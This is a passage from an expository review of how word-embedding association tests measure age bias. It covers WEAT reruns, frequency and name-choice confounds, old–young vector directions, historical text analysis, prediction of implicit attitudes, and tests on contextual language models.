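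A recent rerun suggests another reason. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran the ten tests on seven models, including what appears to be the same Google News embedding. On that embedding, their age test gave d = 0.72 and p = .077, and eight of their ten results agree with the 2017 figures to within 0.1. The exceptions are the age test and one race test, the only two for which Caliskan and colleagues used the short lists of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. The other pleasantness tests used 25 of each.

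Ono and colleagues probably used the longer lists throughout. Two of the race tests use the same names and are supposed to differ only in their attribute words. In the 2017 paper, their effects in word2vec were 1.24 with the long lists and 0.72 with the short ones, but Ono and colleagues report 1.31 for both. If this explanation is right, the same 16 names in the same embedding show no age effect with one set of attribute words and a fairly large one with another. With only eight words on each side, chance associations can easily affect the result. "War", for instance, might lie close to "Cecil" and "Wilbert" because men with those names were the right age to fight in a world war.

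| Embedding | Study | d | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 840 billion tokens of web text | Caliskan and colleagues | 1.21 | below .01 |
| word2vec, Google News | Caliskan and colleagues | −0.08 | .57 |
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire | Ono and colleagues | 0.75 | .069 |
| word2vec, Google News | Ono and colleagues | 0.72 | .077 |

Only one of the four results is significant. The other three are not strong evidence against an age effect, because a test with eight names on each side reaches p = .05 only when d reaches somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9, a large effect by the usual convention.

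Ono and colleagues also repeated the tests after whitening the embeddings. Whitening shifts and rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which stops a few dominant directions from inflating or hiding differences between cosines. The age effect fell to 0.39 in GloVe and 0.33 in word2vec, and neither was close to significant. The whitened figure is probably the better one for GloVe, because whitening also brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity. In word2vec, whose vectors were already fairly evenly spread, whitening improved the match with one set of ratings and worsened it with two others.

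### Both sets of names lie nearer to pleasant words

A positive d means that young people's names lean more toward pleasant words than old people's names do, not necessarily that young names are pleasant and old names unpleasant. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) notes that several combinations of closeness and distance can produce the same large effect.

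Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, developed a version of the test that separates these possibilities. It reports results at three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary d. Level 2 gives each set of names an effect size of its own, without reference to the other set. For a set of names T, the researchers first calculate how close each attribute word lies to the set as a whole, u(T, a), which is the mean cosine between that word and all the names. They then compare the pleasant words with the unpleasant ones:

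d(T) = (mean of u over A − mean of u over B) / (standard deviation of u over A and B together)

The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles the attribute words and keeps the names fixed. Level 3 gives the unstandardised mean cosines and their standard deviations.

Wolfe and colleagues applied the method to the GloVe vectors and word lists used in 2017 and obtained the same overall effect of 1.21. The results for the other levels follow, with differences calculated from the rounded means.

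| | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | Difference | Level 2 effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young names | .20 | .11 | .09 | 1.09 |
| Old names | .07 | .02 | .05 | 0.94 |

Both sets of names lie significantly closer to the pleasant words. The age test therefore shows that GloVe associates old people's names with pleasantness less strongly than it does young people's names, not that it associates them with unpleasantness. The comparison of musical instruments with weapons has a similar overall effect (1.53), but there instruments lean towards pleasant words and weapons towards unpleasant ones. Among the ten tests, this split appears only in that comparison and the one of flowers with insects, not in any test about groups of people.

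Wolfe and colleagues divide each difference by its own standard deviation, so the Level 2 effect sizes for young and old names are nearly equal even though the difference is almost twice as large for young names. Young names are also closer than old names to both pleasant and unpleasant words, which the effect sizes do not show. Old names are only weakly associated with either kind of word, and their cosine with pleasant words (.07) is lower than that of young names with unpleasant words (.11).

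Names such as Mortimer and Wilbert may score as less pleasant partly because the training text contained too few examples of them near the attribute words. Wolfe and colleagues suggest this explanation for the Black names in the race tests, which had mean cosines between −.01 and .02 with every set of attribute words. If all of a name's cosines are close to zero, the difference between its pleasant and unpleasant cosines will also be small, and a WEAT will count the name as less pleasant than Michelle even if the training text contains nothing negative about it.

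### How a gap of .04 becomes an effect of 1.21

The young names' mean association is .09 and the old names' is .05, so the gap between them is .04 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 for each cosine. For d to be 1.21, the standard deviation of the 16 associations must be about .033:

.04 / .033 = 1.21

The division makes a small gap look large because the names vary so little among themselves. If the associations had the same means but were twice as spread out, d would be about 0.6, and the test would no longer be significant. (The published means are rounded to two decimals, so the true gap could be anything from .02 to .06, with a matching change in the standard deviation.)

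The gap between instruments and weapons in the same embedding is about .10, two and a half times the .04 gap between young and old names, but its d is only a quarter larger. The .04 gap is also smaller than the standard deviation of the cosines between single names and single attribute words, which is .07 to .09, depending on the set. An individual old name will therefore often be closer to a particular pleasant word than an individual young name is.

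Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) show in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that if each target set and each attribute set contains only one word, d is always 2 or −2, whatever the size of the gap, because the standard deviation is exactly half the gap. In one example, "dog" and "cat" differ by only .001 in their relative closeness to "womanly" and "manly", and d is still 2. The outcome also depends on the attribute words. "Door" counts as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "woman" and "man".

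They describe these contrived results as highly significant, with p-values of 0, but the zeros result from how a WEAT calculates p, as the share of possible divisions of the words that have a larger statistic than the real division. Two words allow only two divisions, so the share is zero whenever the real division has the larger statistic. If the real division were included in the count, p would be .5. The age test has 12,870 divisions, so this problem hardly affects it. Standardisation is still a problem, because multiplying every association by a tenth would leave d unchanged. This means d measures how consistently the embedding separates two sets of names, not how far apart it places them.

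Consistency may be the more useful measure for studying what people write, since a small difference that holds for nearly every name is unlikely to come from just one or two of them. The unstandardised gap, which surprisingly few studies report, is at least as important for predicting whether a sentiment tool will treat Ethel worse than Tiffany.

### Rare names and common names

The names Ethel and Wilbert almost certainly appear less often in recent text than Michelle and Eric, and word frequency affects embeddings in ways unrelated to attitudes. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest example, although it concerns race. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. A rare name can therefore end up near unpleasant words because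 both are rare.

The researchers adapted a word2vec embedding to tweets from each of 214 US metropolitan areas and ran a WEAT on Black and white names in each version. Areas with higher anti-Black scores also had residents with stronger anti-Black preferences on the Implicit Association Test, with a correlation of .23. But when the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white names, the coefficient fell to .06 and was no longer significant. The WEAT scores mostly reflected how rare Black names were in each area's tweets, rather than prejudice.

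The study compares places and does not estimate how much of the bias in any one embedding comes from frequency. Two details suggest that the mechanism does not fully account for the age results. In GloVe, the old names lie further from the unpleasant words than the young names do (.02 against .11), but they should lie closer if rarity had pulled them towards those words. The 2017 test also found no age effect in Google News, as it should have if rare names always looked unpleasant. Rarity could still be responsible in the simpler way already described, by leaving old names only weakly associated with everything.

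Shuffling the training text is a more direct check. Each word keeps its frequency, but the words around it are random, so a sound measure should find no bias. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that in shuffled Wikipedia text, cosine-based gender scores still varied with word frequency in both word2vec and GloVe, which shows that the measure caused the pattern. A score based on how often words occur together showed no clear dependence on frequency. The same check would suit the age test. If d stayed above zero after shuffling, that part of the effect could not come from what people write about old people.

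The frequency of the attribute words also matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a word can be equally strongly tied to two attribute words, as measured by dot products, but have unequal cosines with them. The cosine with the more frequent word is lower because frequent words have longer vectors. They note that this seldom causes trouble with pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be similarly balanced.

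The test subtracts the old names' associations from the young names', which would remove this error only if it were the same for every name. The error grows with the strength of a name's ties to the attribute words in general, and those ties are stronger for the young names, so some of it will remain. Its direction is uncertain. If "love" and "happy" are more frequent than "agony" and "nasty", it would reduce the young names' advantage, so the true gap could be larger than .04. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), which found that WEAT scores failed to predict bias in working systems, also lists sensitivity to word frequency among the test's known problems.

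### How old the names sound

A name signals age because parents' tastes change, so each list of "young" names goes out of date. The names in the 2017 test come from a paper published in 2002. A Tiffany who was 20 that year is 44 in 2026. Rerunning the test on new text with the same lists therefore compares the names of middle-aged people with the names of people who are very old or have died.

In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) showed American first names to 830 people in an online survey and asked how old an average person with each name would be. The 228 names included two from the 2017 test, Tiffany and Brad, whose average estimated ages were 32 and 35. None of the eight old names was in the survey, but its oldest-sounding name, Deloris, averaged only 66, so it seems hard to suggest advanced old age with a first name alone.

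Johfre also found that perceived ages often disagree with birth records. People tend to underestimate the age of old names, and names that stayed popular for a long time, such as Anna and Charlie, sound younger than the records imply. An IAT depends on perceived age, because participants react to the name. A name's embedding, by contrast, reflects whoever the name refers to in the training text, including celebrities, fictional characters and people who died decades ago. Ethel may appear on the web mostly in obituaries and family trees, in which case its vector would reflect death and genealogy as much as old age.

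Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, used US Social Security records to find names that were common in the early 1900s and names that were common in the late 1900s and early 2000s. In an embedding trained on Wikipedia, a WEAT with these names gave an effect of 0.915 in favour of youth. This is weak support for the 2017 result, although it comes from new names and new text. Dev and Phillips needed half of the names for another purpose, which probably left five on each side, and an effect of that size would not normally be significant with so few names. They report no p-value.

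Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *WordBias*, credit their own lists to Dev and Phillips. WordBias is a visual tool for exploring associations in static embeddings, and it scores a word by whether it lies closer to the average vector of the young names or of the old ones. Its lists have no name in common with those of 2017:

- **Young:** Aaron, Alison, Arthur, Aubrey, Daniel, Ethan, Jacob, Jamie, Miranda, Taylor
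- **Old:** Amy, Edward, Elizabeth, Henry, Horace, John, Mary, Ruth, Susie, William

Johfre's survey included nine of these 20 names, and its results don't support the division.

| Name | List in WordBias | Mean perceived age |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan | Young | 27.8 |
| Aubrey | Young | 28.3 |
| Amy | Old | 34.8 |
| Elizabeth | Old | 38.6 |
| William | Old | 41.8 |
| John | Old | 43.2 |
| Edward | Old | 46.1 |
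| Henry | Old | 50.4 |
| Arthur | Young | 52.8 |

Arthur, on the young list, sounds older than any of the old names in the table, and Amy sounds about as old as Brad, a young name in the 2017 test. The old names here are not rare, which removes one problem, but six of the ten (Edward, Elizabeth, Henry, John, Mary and William) belonged to English monarchs, and several are biblical. In the Google News embedding, WordBias places "beautiful" on the old side and "terror" on the young side, the reverse of what the 2017 GloVe result would suggest. It also associates "castle" and "aristocratic" with being rich, old and white, so the "old" score may partly measure association with royalty.

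Ghai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to choose such words and that the choice strongly affects the scores. Researchers could at least have people rate the names for age first, and match the two lists for frequency. Race would still be a problem, because older-sounding names were much more likely to seem white in Johfre's survey, and Leroy was the only name that sounded both clearly Black and over 40. An age test based on American first names is therefore mostly a test about older white people, and researchers studying older Black Americans would need another way to indicate age.

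## Old age across whole vocabularies, different texts and human attitudes

First names reflect race, rarity and famous namesakes as well as age, and the usual age test uses only eight names for each age group. Researchers can avoid names by measuring where other words lie between "old" and "young". This works for any word in the vocabulary, so a study can use thousands of words rather than the few dozen in a WEAT. Such studies have found that pleasant words lean slightly towards youth in every embedding examined. They have also raised the harder question of whether this lean is a bias.

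### The old–young direction

Researchers build an old–young direction by subtracting the vector for "young" from the vector for "old". The two vectors usually lie close together because both words describe people and concern age. Subtraction removes what they share and leaves the difference in how writers use them.

In the invented space used earlier, "old" was (2, 1, 2), "frail" was (1, 2, 2) and "lively" was (2, −2, 1). Suppose that "young" is (2, −1, 2), which gives it a cosine of .78 with "old". The direction is then:

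old − young = (2, 1, 2) − (2, −1, 2) = (0, 2, 0)

Only the second number matters here. A word's position is its cosine with this direction, positive on the old side and negative on the young side.

| Word | Cosine with "old" | Cosine with "young" | Difference | Position on the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frail | .89 | .44 | .44 | .67 |
| lively | .44 | .89 | −.44 | −.67 |

The position is always the difference multiplied by the same number, here 1.5. With "old" and "young" scaled to length 1, the general formula is:

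position of w = (cos(w, old) − cos(w, young)) / |old − young|

A direction therefore measures much the same thing as a WEAT, which also subtracts one set of cosines from another.

Subtracting "young" from "old" doesn't solve the problem that a static embedding merges all the uses of "old". The resulting direction still reflects old shoes and old movies, because their opposites are new shoes and new movies. Adding words such as "elderly", which nearly always describe people, reduces the problem.

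### Moving 500 adjectives towards old or young

In the second phase of their 2018 study, Díaz and colleagues took the 500 most common English adjectives, added the vector for "old" to each, subtracted the vector for "young", and looked up the word nearest to the result. They also did the reverse, adding "young" and subtracting "old". In one embedding, "stubborn" became "obstinate" when shifted toward "old" and "courageous" when shifted toward "young". "Unique" became "distinctive" with the old shift and "innovative" with the young one. As a control, the researchers looked up the word nearest to each unshifted adjective, which for "stubborn" was also "obstinate".

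They repeated this in ten GloVe embeddings, four trained on Wikipedia and newswire, two on web pages and four on tweets. They put each adjective into three sentences, in which a man, a woman or a person went to the movies, had a lot of trouble understanding, or wrote an amazing novel. The 15 sentiment tools from the swap test labelled all 135,000 resulting sentences, producing 2,025,000 labels.

The table gives the odds ratios for a positive or negative label, relative to the control adjective. The last two columns show how large a difference these ratios would make if the tools had divided the control sentences evenly between positive, neutral and negative.

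| Adjective | Ratio for a positive label (95% interval) | Ratio for a negative label (95% interval) | Positive labels | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted towards "old" | 0.91 (0.899 to 0.921) | 1.03 (1.017 to 1.045) | 31% | 35% |
| Control | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Shifted towards "young" | 1.09 (1.075 to 1.101) | 0.94 (0.926 to 0.952) | 36% | 31% |

These effects are small. A shift in either direction changes the share of positive labels by two or three percentage points. The odds of a positive label are about 1.2 times as high for the "young" adjectives as for the "old" ones, compared with 1.66 times for the group of tools that produced the swap test's headline result.

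The intervals are narrow because there are so many labels, but the labels are far from independent. A tool that adds up word scores gives "obstinate" the same score whether the sentence is about a man or a woman, so many of the sentences repeat a single measurement. The large number of labels also makes trivial differences statistically significant in the separate results for each tool. Nine of the 15 tools gave positive labels significantly more often to the "young" adjectives than to the controls, and 12 gave them significantly less often to the "old" ones. Eleven gave fewer negative labels to the "young" adjectives, but the results for negative labels on the "old" ones were mixed. The pattern is fairly consistent across tools, but these counts don't measure its size in any of them.

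Unlike the swap test, this design has a control, and the gap appears to come about equally from the old and young sides. This is weak evidence about whether writers dislike old age or value youth, because the arithmetic moves each adjective equally far in both directions, so any steady trend in pleasantness from old to young would produce roughly equal gaps.

A bigger difficulty is that the sentences never mention age. "Obstinate" is a less flattering word than "courageous", so a sentiment tool should score it lower. This phase is therefore better evidence about the embeddings than about how sentiment tools treat implicit signs of age, which Díaz and colleagues present it as testing. Scores from the 15 tools show that moving towards "old" in the embeddings tends to lead to less flattering words. Someone who ran one of these tools on the bloggers' posts would see the effect only if the bloggers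 themselves chose such adjectives for older people.

### Correlations over thousands of labelled words

Rozado (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias and the Biases of the Bias Catchers*, used words that people had already labelled as positive or negative, instead of using sentiment tools. Age was a side issue. Rozado mainly argued that researchers had concentrated on gender and race and had overlooked other associations, especially one between conservative politics and negative words. Only three of the 29 papers Rozado found on bias in word embeddings mentioned age.

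Rozado added up the vectors for "old", "aged", "elderly" and "elders" to represent old age, and those for "young", "youth", "youthful", "youngness" and "youthfulness" to represent youth. Rozado then scaled both sums to length 1 and subtracted old from young, which gave an axis on which positive values mean youth. In seven ready-made embeddings, Rozado located 3,623 words on this axis and correlated their positions with their labels in the Harvard General Inquirer, a word list that researchers have long used to analyse texts. Rozado repeated this with the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from the longer WEAT lists.

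| Embedding | Training text | Correlation, 3,623 words | Correlation, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | .25 | .36 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia and newswire | .13 | .24 |
| GloVe | Twitter | .22 | .42 |
| GloVe | Web pages, 42 billion tokens | .17 | .34 |
| GloVe | Web pages, 840 billion tokens | .18 | .37 |
| fastText | Web pages, 600 billion tokens | .30 | .37 |
| fastText | Wikipedia, web pages and news | .24 | .41 |
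| Average | | .21 | .36 |

All 14 correlations are positive, so pleasant words tend to be associated with youth in every embedding. The longer list gives more reliable figures, because a correlation from 50 words can easily be off by .2 or more.

A correlation of .21 is modest. If there are about as many positive words as negative ones and each group follows a bell curve, a random positive word lies nearer to youth than a random negative word does about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across the seven embeddings, this figure ranges from 57% to 67%. The same 3,623 words gave average correlations of .47 on a direction from poor to rich and .62 on one from ugly to beautiful, so age is far from the strongest association in these vectors.

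The results also help explain why the name tests contradicted each other. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues found a large age effect in the GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens and none in Google News. With the old–young direction, Google News has the higher correlation (.25 against .18 for GloVe). Evidently, Google News also contains an association between youth and pleasant words, and the 2017 test missed it because of the words chosen.

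### Sadness, hostility and knowledge

Rozado then replaced the General Inquirer list with 16 other lexicons, including the WEAT words. Across all 17, the average age correlation was .20, but it varied a good deal with the kind of word. The table gives some results, each averaged over the seven embeddings.

| Lexicon | Words | Correlation with youth |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and sad adjectives | 122 | .50 |
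| Intelligent and dull adjectives | 38 | .33 |
| Nice and mean adjectives | 228 | .22 |
| Virtue and vice | 1,277 | .16 |
| Affiliation and hostility | 1,176 | .01 |
| Cooperation and conflict | 294 | −.04 |
| Gain and loss of enlightenment | 151 | −.25 |

In these embeddings, youth is most clearly associated with happiness, and old age lies nearer to sadness than youth does. Neither is more closely associated with hostility or conflict. Words for enlightenment, meaning the gain of knowledge or insight, lean towards old age. The intelligent and dull adjectives lean the other way, but there are only 38 of them. A single score for "positive" and "negative" hides these differences.

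Rozado checked the method in several ways, most fully in the version published in PLOS ONE, *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2020). Positive words fell at the expected end of directions from death to life, from disease to health and from dictatorship to democracy. Changing the type of correlation made little difference. Rozado also randomly deleted a quarter, half or three-quarters of the words in the lists that define each direction, repeating each test 500 times. Deleting a quarter hardly affected the average results, and the larger deletions often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them. The age lists contain only four and five words, however, so deleting a quarter removes about one word from each.

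Results from different embeddings were also similar, with an average correlation of .77 across all the directions Rozado tested. Rozado takes this as a sign that the embeddings independently capture the same associations, but they are not fully independent, because several were trained on overlapping text. Three were trained on the Common Crawl collection of web pages, and two at least partly on Wikipedia.

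These checks do not address the tone of the words used to build the direction. "Youthful" and "youthfulness" are usually compliments, whereas "aged" and "elderly" are neutral at best. "Elders" is respectful, which compensates a little, but the young end of the direction could still lean towards pleasantness more because of tone than age. Deleting words at random is a poor test for this, since many of the shortened lists still contain a compliment. A better test would be to build the direction only from matched pairs, such as "older" and "younger".

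### Wikipedia, tweets and debate forums

Embeddings learn from text, so their age associations might vary with who wrote it. Díaz and colleagues found the least bias in the Wikipedia embeddings and the most in the Twitter ones. They warn that they could not separate the effect of the source from that of the number of dimensions, because no vector size was available for all three sources. Vectors with fewer dimensions hold less information about each word, and the Twitter vectors had 25 to 200 dimensions while the Wikipedia vectors had 50 to 300. However, Wikipedia and Twitter embeddings are both available with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, so comparing them at those sizes would have removed the problem for these two sources.

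Rozado's figures for GloVe follow the same order, with .13 for Wikipedia, .17 and .18 for web pages and .22 for Twitter. Both studies downloaded the same set of vectors, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, but it does show that the order doesn't depend on adjectives or sentiment tools.

The program that builds the vectors seems to matter at least as much as the text. On web pages, fastText gave a correlation of .30, while GloVe gave .17 and .18, a bigger gap than the one between Wikipedia and Twitter. The fastText embedding trained partly on Wikipedia also had a higher correlation than GloVe's Twitter embedding. A fair comparison of sources therefore has to use the same program, the same vector size and similar amounts of text.

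In *Argument from Old Man's View*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020) trained GloVe on three collections of online debates and ran the 2017 name tests on the resulting embeddings. For comparison, they also tested the GloVe web embedding and Numberbatch, whose makers had already tried to reduce its biases.

| Embedding | Effect size d for young and old names |
|---|---|
| Internet Argument Corpus (several forums) | 0.32 |
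| debate.org | 0.40 |
| ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum) | 0.78 |
| Numberbatch | 0.80 |
| GloVe, web pages | 1.25 |

All the effects favour young names, and those for the forums are smaller than the one for the web as a whole. With so few names, none of the forum effects is statistically significant, so the smaller effects don't show that people who argue online think better of the old.

The names are also extremely rare in these online debates. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth counted how often the names appeared in the same sentence as one of the test's pleasant or unpleasant words. The old names did so 3 times in the Internet Argument Corpus, 6 times in debate.org and 14 times in ChangeMyView, compared with 55, 62 and 115 times for the young names. The vectors for Ethel and Mortimer therefore depend almost entirely on other words, and Spliethöver and Wachsmuth doubt that names can represent a social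 group in this kind of text.

The debate.org data include users' ages, and the researchers trained separate embeddings on posts by people under 23 and people of 23 and over. Comparing the two could have shown whether younger writers associate age with unpleasantness more than older ones do. But too few of the names appeared in the younger group's posts to run the test, and only one of the eight old names appeared in the older group's posts. The older group's embedding gave a d of 2.005. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth suspect a rounding error because d should not exceed 2, but that limit applies only to sets of equal size. With one name against eight, the limit is about 3, so the missing names could explain the figure without a rounding error.

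### Two centuries of American writing

Historical text might show whether the association is recent. Ng and Chow (2020), in *Aging Narratives Over 210 Years (1810–2019)*, studied this without embeddings. They combined two collections of American newspapers, magazines, fiction and non-fiction, totalling 600 million words, and searched them for 11 expressions such as "elderly", "old people" and "senior citizen". For each expression and decade, they listed the 100 words that most often appeared within four words of it. Two raters checked that each word referred to an old person, which excluded phrases such as "old shoes" and "old movies". People then rated 14,678 of the neighbouring words from 1 (very negative, such as "frail") to 5 (very positive, such as "wise").

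The average score fell steadily over the 21 decades, from 3.08 to just below the neutral point of 3. The decline is statistically significant (p = .003) but small. Ng and Chow report a fall of 0.142 points per decade, but this can't be right, because the score would then have dropped to about 0.1 on a scale that starts at 1. Their regression slope of −0.0068 per decade implies a fall of about 0.14 points over the whole period.

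The topics changed more visibly than the average. In nineteenth-century newspapers, words for marriage, family and the law appeared around mentions of older people. In the twentieth century, words for hospitals, pensions, taxes and disability replaced them. Magazines and non-fiction books also moved towards illness and care. Fiction, by contrast, continued to connect older people with courtship and romance, while its nineteenth-century theme of war heroism gave way to show business and retirement homes.

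Ng and Chow link the decline to the medicalisation of ageing, and to falling ratings of older people's status, warmth and competence. But the raters scored the same neighbouring words on all these scales, so the link doesn't really explain the decline. A word such as "sick" counts as both medical and negative, so the two measures are bound to move together. The expressions for old people also changed. "Senior citizen" is a twentieth-century term that probably appears more in writing about benefits and services than in family stories. Part of the trend may come from a change in what Americans wrote about rather than in how they felt about old people.

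### Predicting people's implicit attitudes

If embeddings reflect attitudes, they should predict how people respond on the Implicit Association Test. The young-name result in GloVe was in the same direction as the human result, but one match could be due to chance. *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) used 95 versions of the test with about 200,000 complete responses. The topics ranged from dogs and cats to astrology and science, and one version compared old people with young people.

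The researchers tried two ways of predicting test results. One was a WEAT without the division by the standard deviation. The other, their valence estimation model, starts from people's ratings of how pleasant 13,915 ordinary words are. The researchers used these ratings to fit a regression that can estimate any other word's rating from the 300 numbers in its vector. Its estimates correlated at .79 with human ratings for words that were not used to fit it. To predict a test's result, the researchers subtract the estimate for one concept from the estimate for the other.

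Across all the topics, the WEAT explained 13% of the variation in people's average scores and the valence model explained 26%. The age test was one of the clear failures, because the model rated "old people" as more pleasant than "young people" while the participants favoured the young.

Bhatia and Walasek think the test method probably caused this. The human test used pictures, so the researchers had to represent each group by a single, fairly rare phrase. In general, the model explained only 12% of the variation on tests with pictures, compared with 55% on tests with words. When participants supplied additional words for the pictures, the share explained across all tests rose from 26% to 32%.

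The explanation is reasonable, but the prediction may also reflect a real pattern in news text. Journalists often write about "young people" in connection with unemployment, drugs or crime, and perhaps more kindly about "old people". The words nearest to each phrase would help show which explanation is right.

The embedding again appears to be the Google News one. In these vectors, researchers have found no age effect with names and short word lists, a moderate effect with the same names and probably longer lists, a correlation of .25 in favour of youth with the old–young direction, and a preference for the old with two phrases. Any claim that an embedding is biased against the old therefore has to specify which words represented "old".

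Bhatia and Walasek also re-examined the four tests from 2017 that measured pleasantness, including the one with young and old names. The WEAT matched the direction of the human effects in all four, but its correlation with their size was .26, compared with .58 for the valence model. With four data points, even a correlation of .9 would not be significant, so these figures add little evidence.

In their broader results, the valence model predicted implicit scores much better than it predicted anything that people reported about their own feelings. Among the self-reports, it best predicted what respondents thought their culture felt about each topic, explaining 13% of the variation. Embeddings therefore seem to record shared associations more than people's own opinions.

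In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out that old and young people each prefer their own age group when asked directly, yet both favour the young on implicit tests. They see this as a sign that implicit tests measure what a whole society associates with a group, and they expect word embeddings to do the same. They call this the only explanation, which goes too far, because some older people may be reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they would rather be young.

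### Whether a negative association is a bias

Rozado follows other researchers in calling negative associations "biases", but argues that using a single word for all of them is misleading because their causes are often unclear and probably varied.

Illness, death and the loss of friends and partners become more common with age, so even an embedding trained on perfectly fair-minded text would place "frail" nearer to "old" than to "young". Embeddings record other facts too. In the Google News vectors, Rozado found that a job title's position between male and female words follows the share of women in the job. Rozado also found that a car brand's position between cheap and expensive follows its average price, an association that doesn't reflect prejudice.

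Sentiment lexicons add to the problem because they mark words as negative for different reasons. "Sufferer" is a negative word, but a writer who uses it is more likely to be expressing sympathy than contempt. "Widow" and "patient" have sad associations without being insults. The differences between lexicons suggest that such associations explain part of the age result, since the correlation is strongest for happy and sad adjectives and there is none for hostility. They probably don't explain all of it, because mean adjectives also lean towards old age, and meanness does not come with age the way illness does.

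An association that is true of a group can still be unfair to its members. Most of the 70-year-olds people write about are not ill. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a blogger who loves "seeing older non-professional women modelling clothes". The sentence is cheerful and has nothing to do with illness, and a clothing company that scored it lower because of the word "older" would underestimate demand. The researchers also worry about studies of attitudes across the lifespan. If words for old age lower the score by themselves, such a study will find that people write less positively about later life, even in text written to celebrate it.

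Newspapers report on older people who need care more readily than on those who don't, so how often illness appears in text is not a reliable measure of how common it is. The twentieth-century topics that Ng and Chow found may exaggerate the real connection between age and illness, and an embedding trained on such text would reproduce the exaggeration.

There is also evidence that negative stereotypes of age harm the people they describe. Ng and Chow cite research in which people absorb these stereotypes over a lifetime and apply them to themselves once they are old, with links to poorer health and earlier death. This is a strong reason to take ageist language seriously, but it applies to embeddings only indirectly. People absorb stereotypes from what they read and hear, so an embedding can do this kind of harm only if some system turns its associations into text or decisions that reach people.

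Whether the association between old age and decline is a problem depends largely on how the data is used. A historian studying how Americans wrote about age needs the association left in, because it is part of what they are studying. But if a company scores comments by or about older people, the association causes an error whenever it changes the score of a sentence that has nothing to do with decline. Training the tool on older people's writing may not remove that error. Díaz and colleagues point out that older people absorb ageist messages too, so the tool could learn the same associations from them.

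## Association tests on contextual embeddings

A language model's vector for the name "Ethel" changes from sentence to sentence, so an age test can give different results with different sentences. Published age effects in language models range from −0.68, which favours the old, to 1.27, which favours the young. The models differ, but much of this range probably comes from how researchers obtain and compare the vectors.

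### Choosing a sentence, a layer and a token

The most obvious choice in these tests is which sentence to put the word in. BERT computes a word's vector from the whole sentence, so neither "Ethel won the lottery" nor "Ethel died in hospital" would give a neutral sample of the name. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, computes each vector only from the word itself and the words before it. Because "Ethel" comes first in both sentences, it gets the same vector in each.

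Researchers also have to choose which layer's vectors to use. A language model computes its vectors in stages, called layers, and each layer has its own vector for each word. Researchers usually choose the top layer, where context has had the most influence, but cosines can be less reliable there. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) computed cosine-based valence scores for 399 words in every layer of GPT-Neo, an open 24-layer model, and compared them with people's ratings. The correlation was .82 halfway up and .56 at the top.

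Rare words cause another difficulty, because language models split them into pieces, or tokens. "Wilbert" might become "Wil" and "bert", each with its own vector. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of handling this. In Llama 3, an open model from Meta, valence scores from a word's last piece correlated at .86 with human ratings, and scores from its first piece at only .41, probably because the model computes the first piece's vector without the rest of the word. This matters for the age test because a model is more likely to split the rare old names than "Eric" or "Michelle".

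### Names in bland templates

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into templates that add as little meaning as possible. The templates for a name include "This is Ethel", "Ethel is there" and "The person's name is Ethel". Pleasant and unpleasant words go into similar sentences, such as "There is love" and "This is evil". The test then runs an ordinary WEAT with one vector per sentence. For BERT, the researchers used the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, they used the vector of the last word, and for ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, they averaged the vectors of all the words.

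The paper's example uses eight templates for each name. An age test built this way compares 64 sentences about the eight young names with 64 about the eight old ones. The permutation test then counts the eight sentences about Ethel as separate pieces of evidence, but extra sentences don't make up for having so few names. Counting them separately probably explains why May and colleagues got more significant results from sentences than from single words, even though the effects tended to be smaller.

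The researchers ran all ten of the 2017 tests on seven programs that turn sentences into vectors. The main paper prints only some of the results and omits the age test. In those results, ELMo, GPT and BERT all placed flowers nearer than insects to pleasant words, with effect sizes between 0.42 and 0.81. None of the three placed white names significantly nearer than Black names to pleasant words, although averaged GloVe vectors did.

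Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, suspected that the vector of a whole sentence can hide a bias, so they ran the tests on the word alone, on the whole sentence, and on the word's own vector within the sentence. Their summary combines age and disability, for six tests per model. In both sizes of BERT, none of the six was significant in the expected direction, so BERT showed no age effect by any method. Averaged GloVe vectors allow only four tests, and three were significant, so at least one age test was. The smallest GPT-2 had two significant results out of six and the next size up had one, but the summary doesn't show whether they concerned age.

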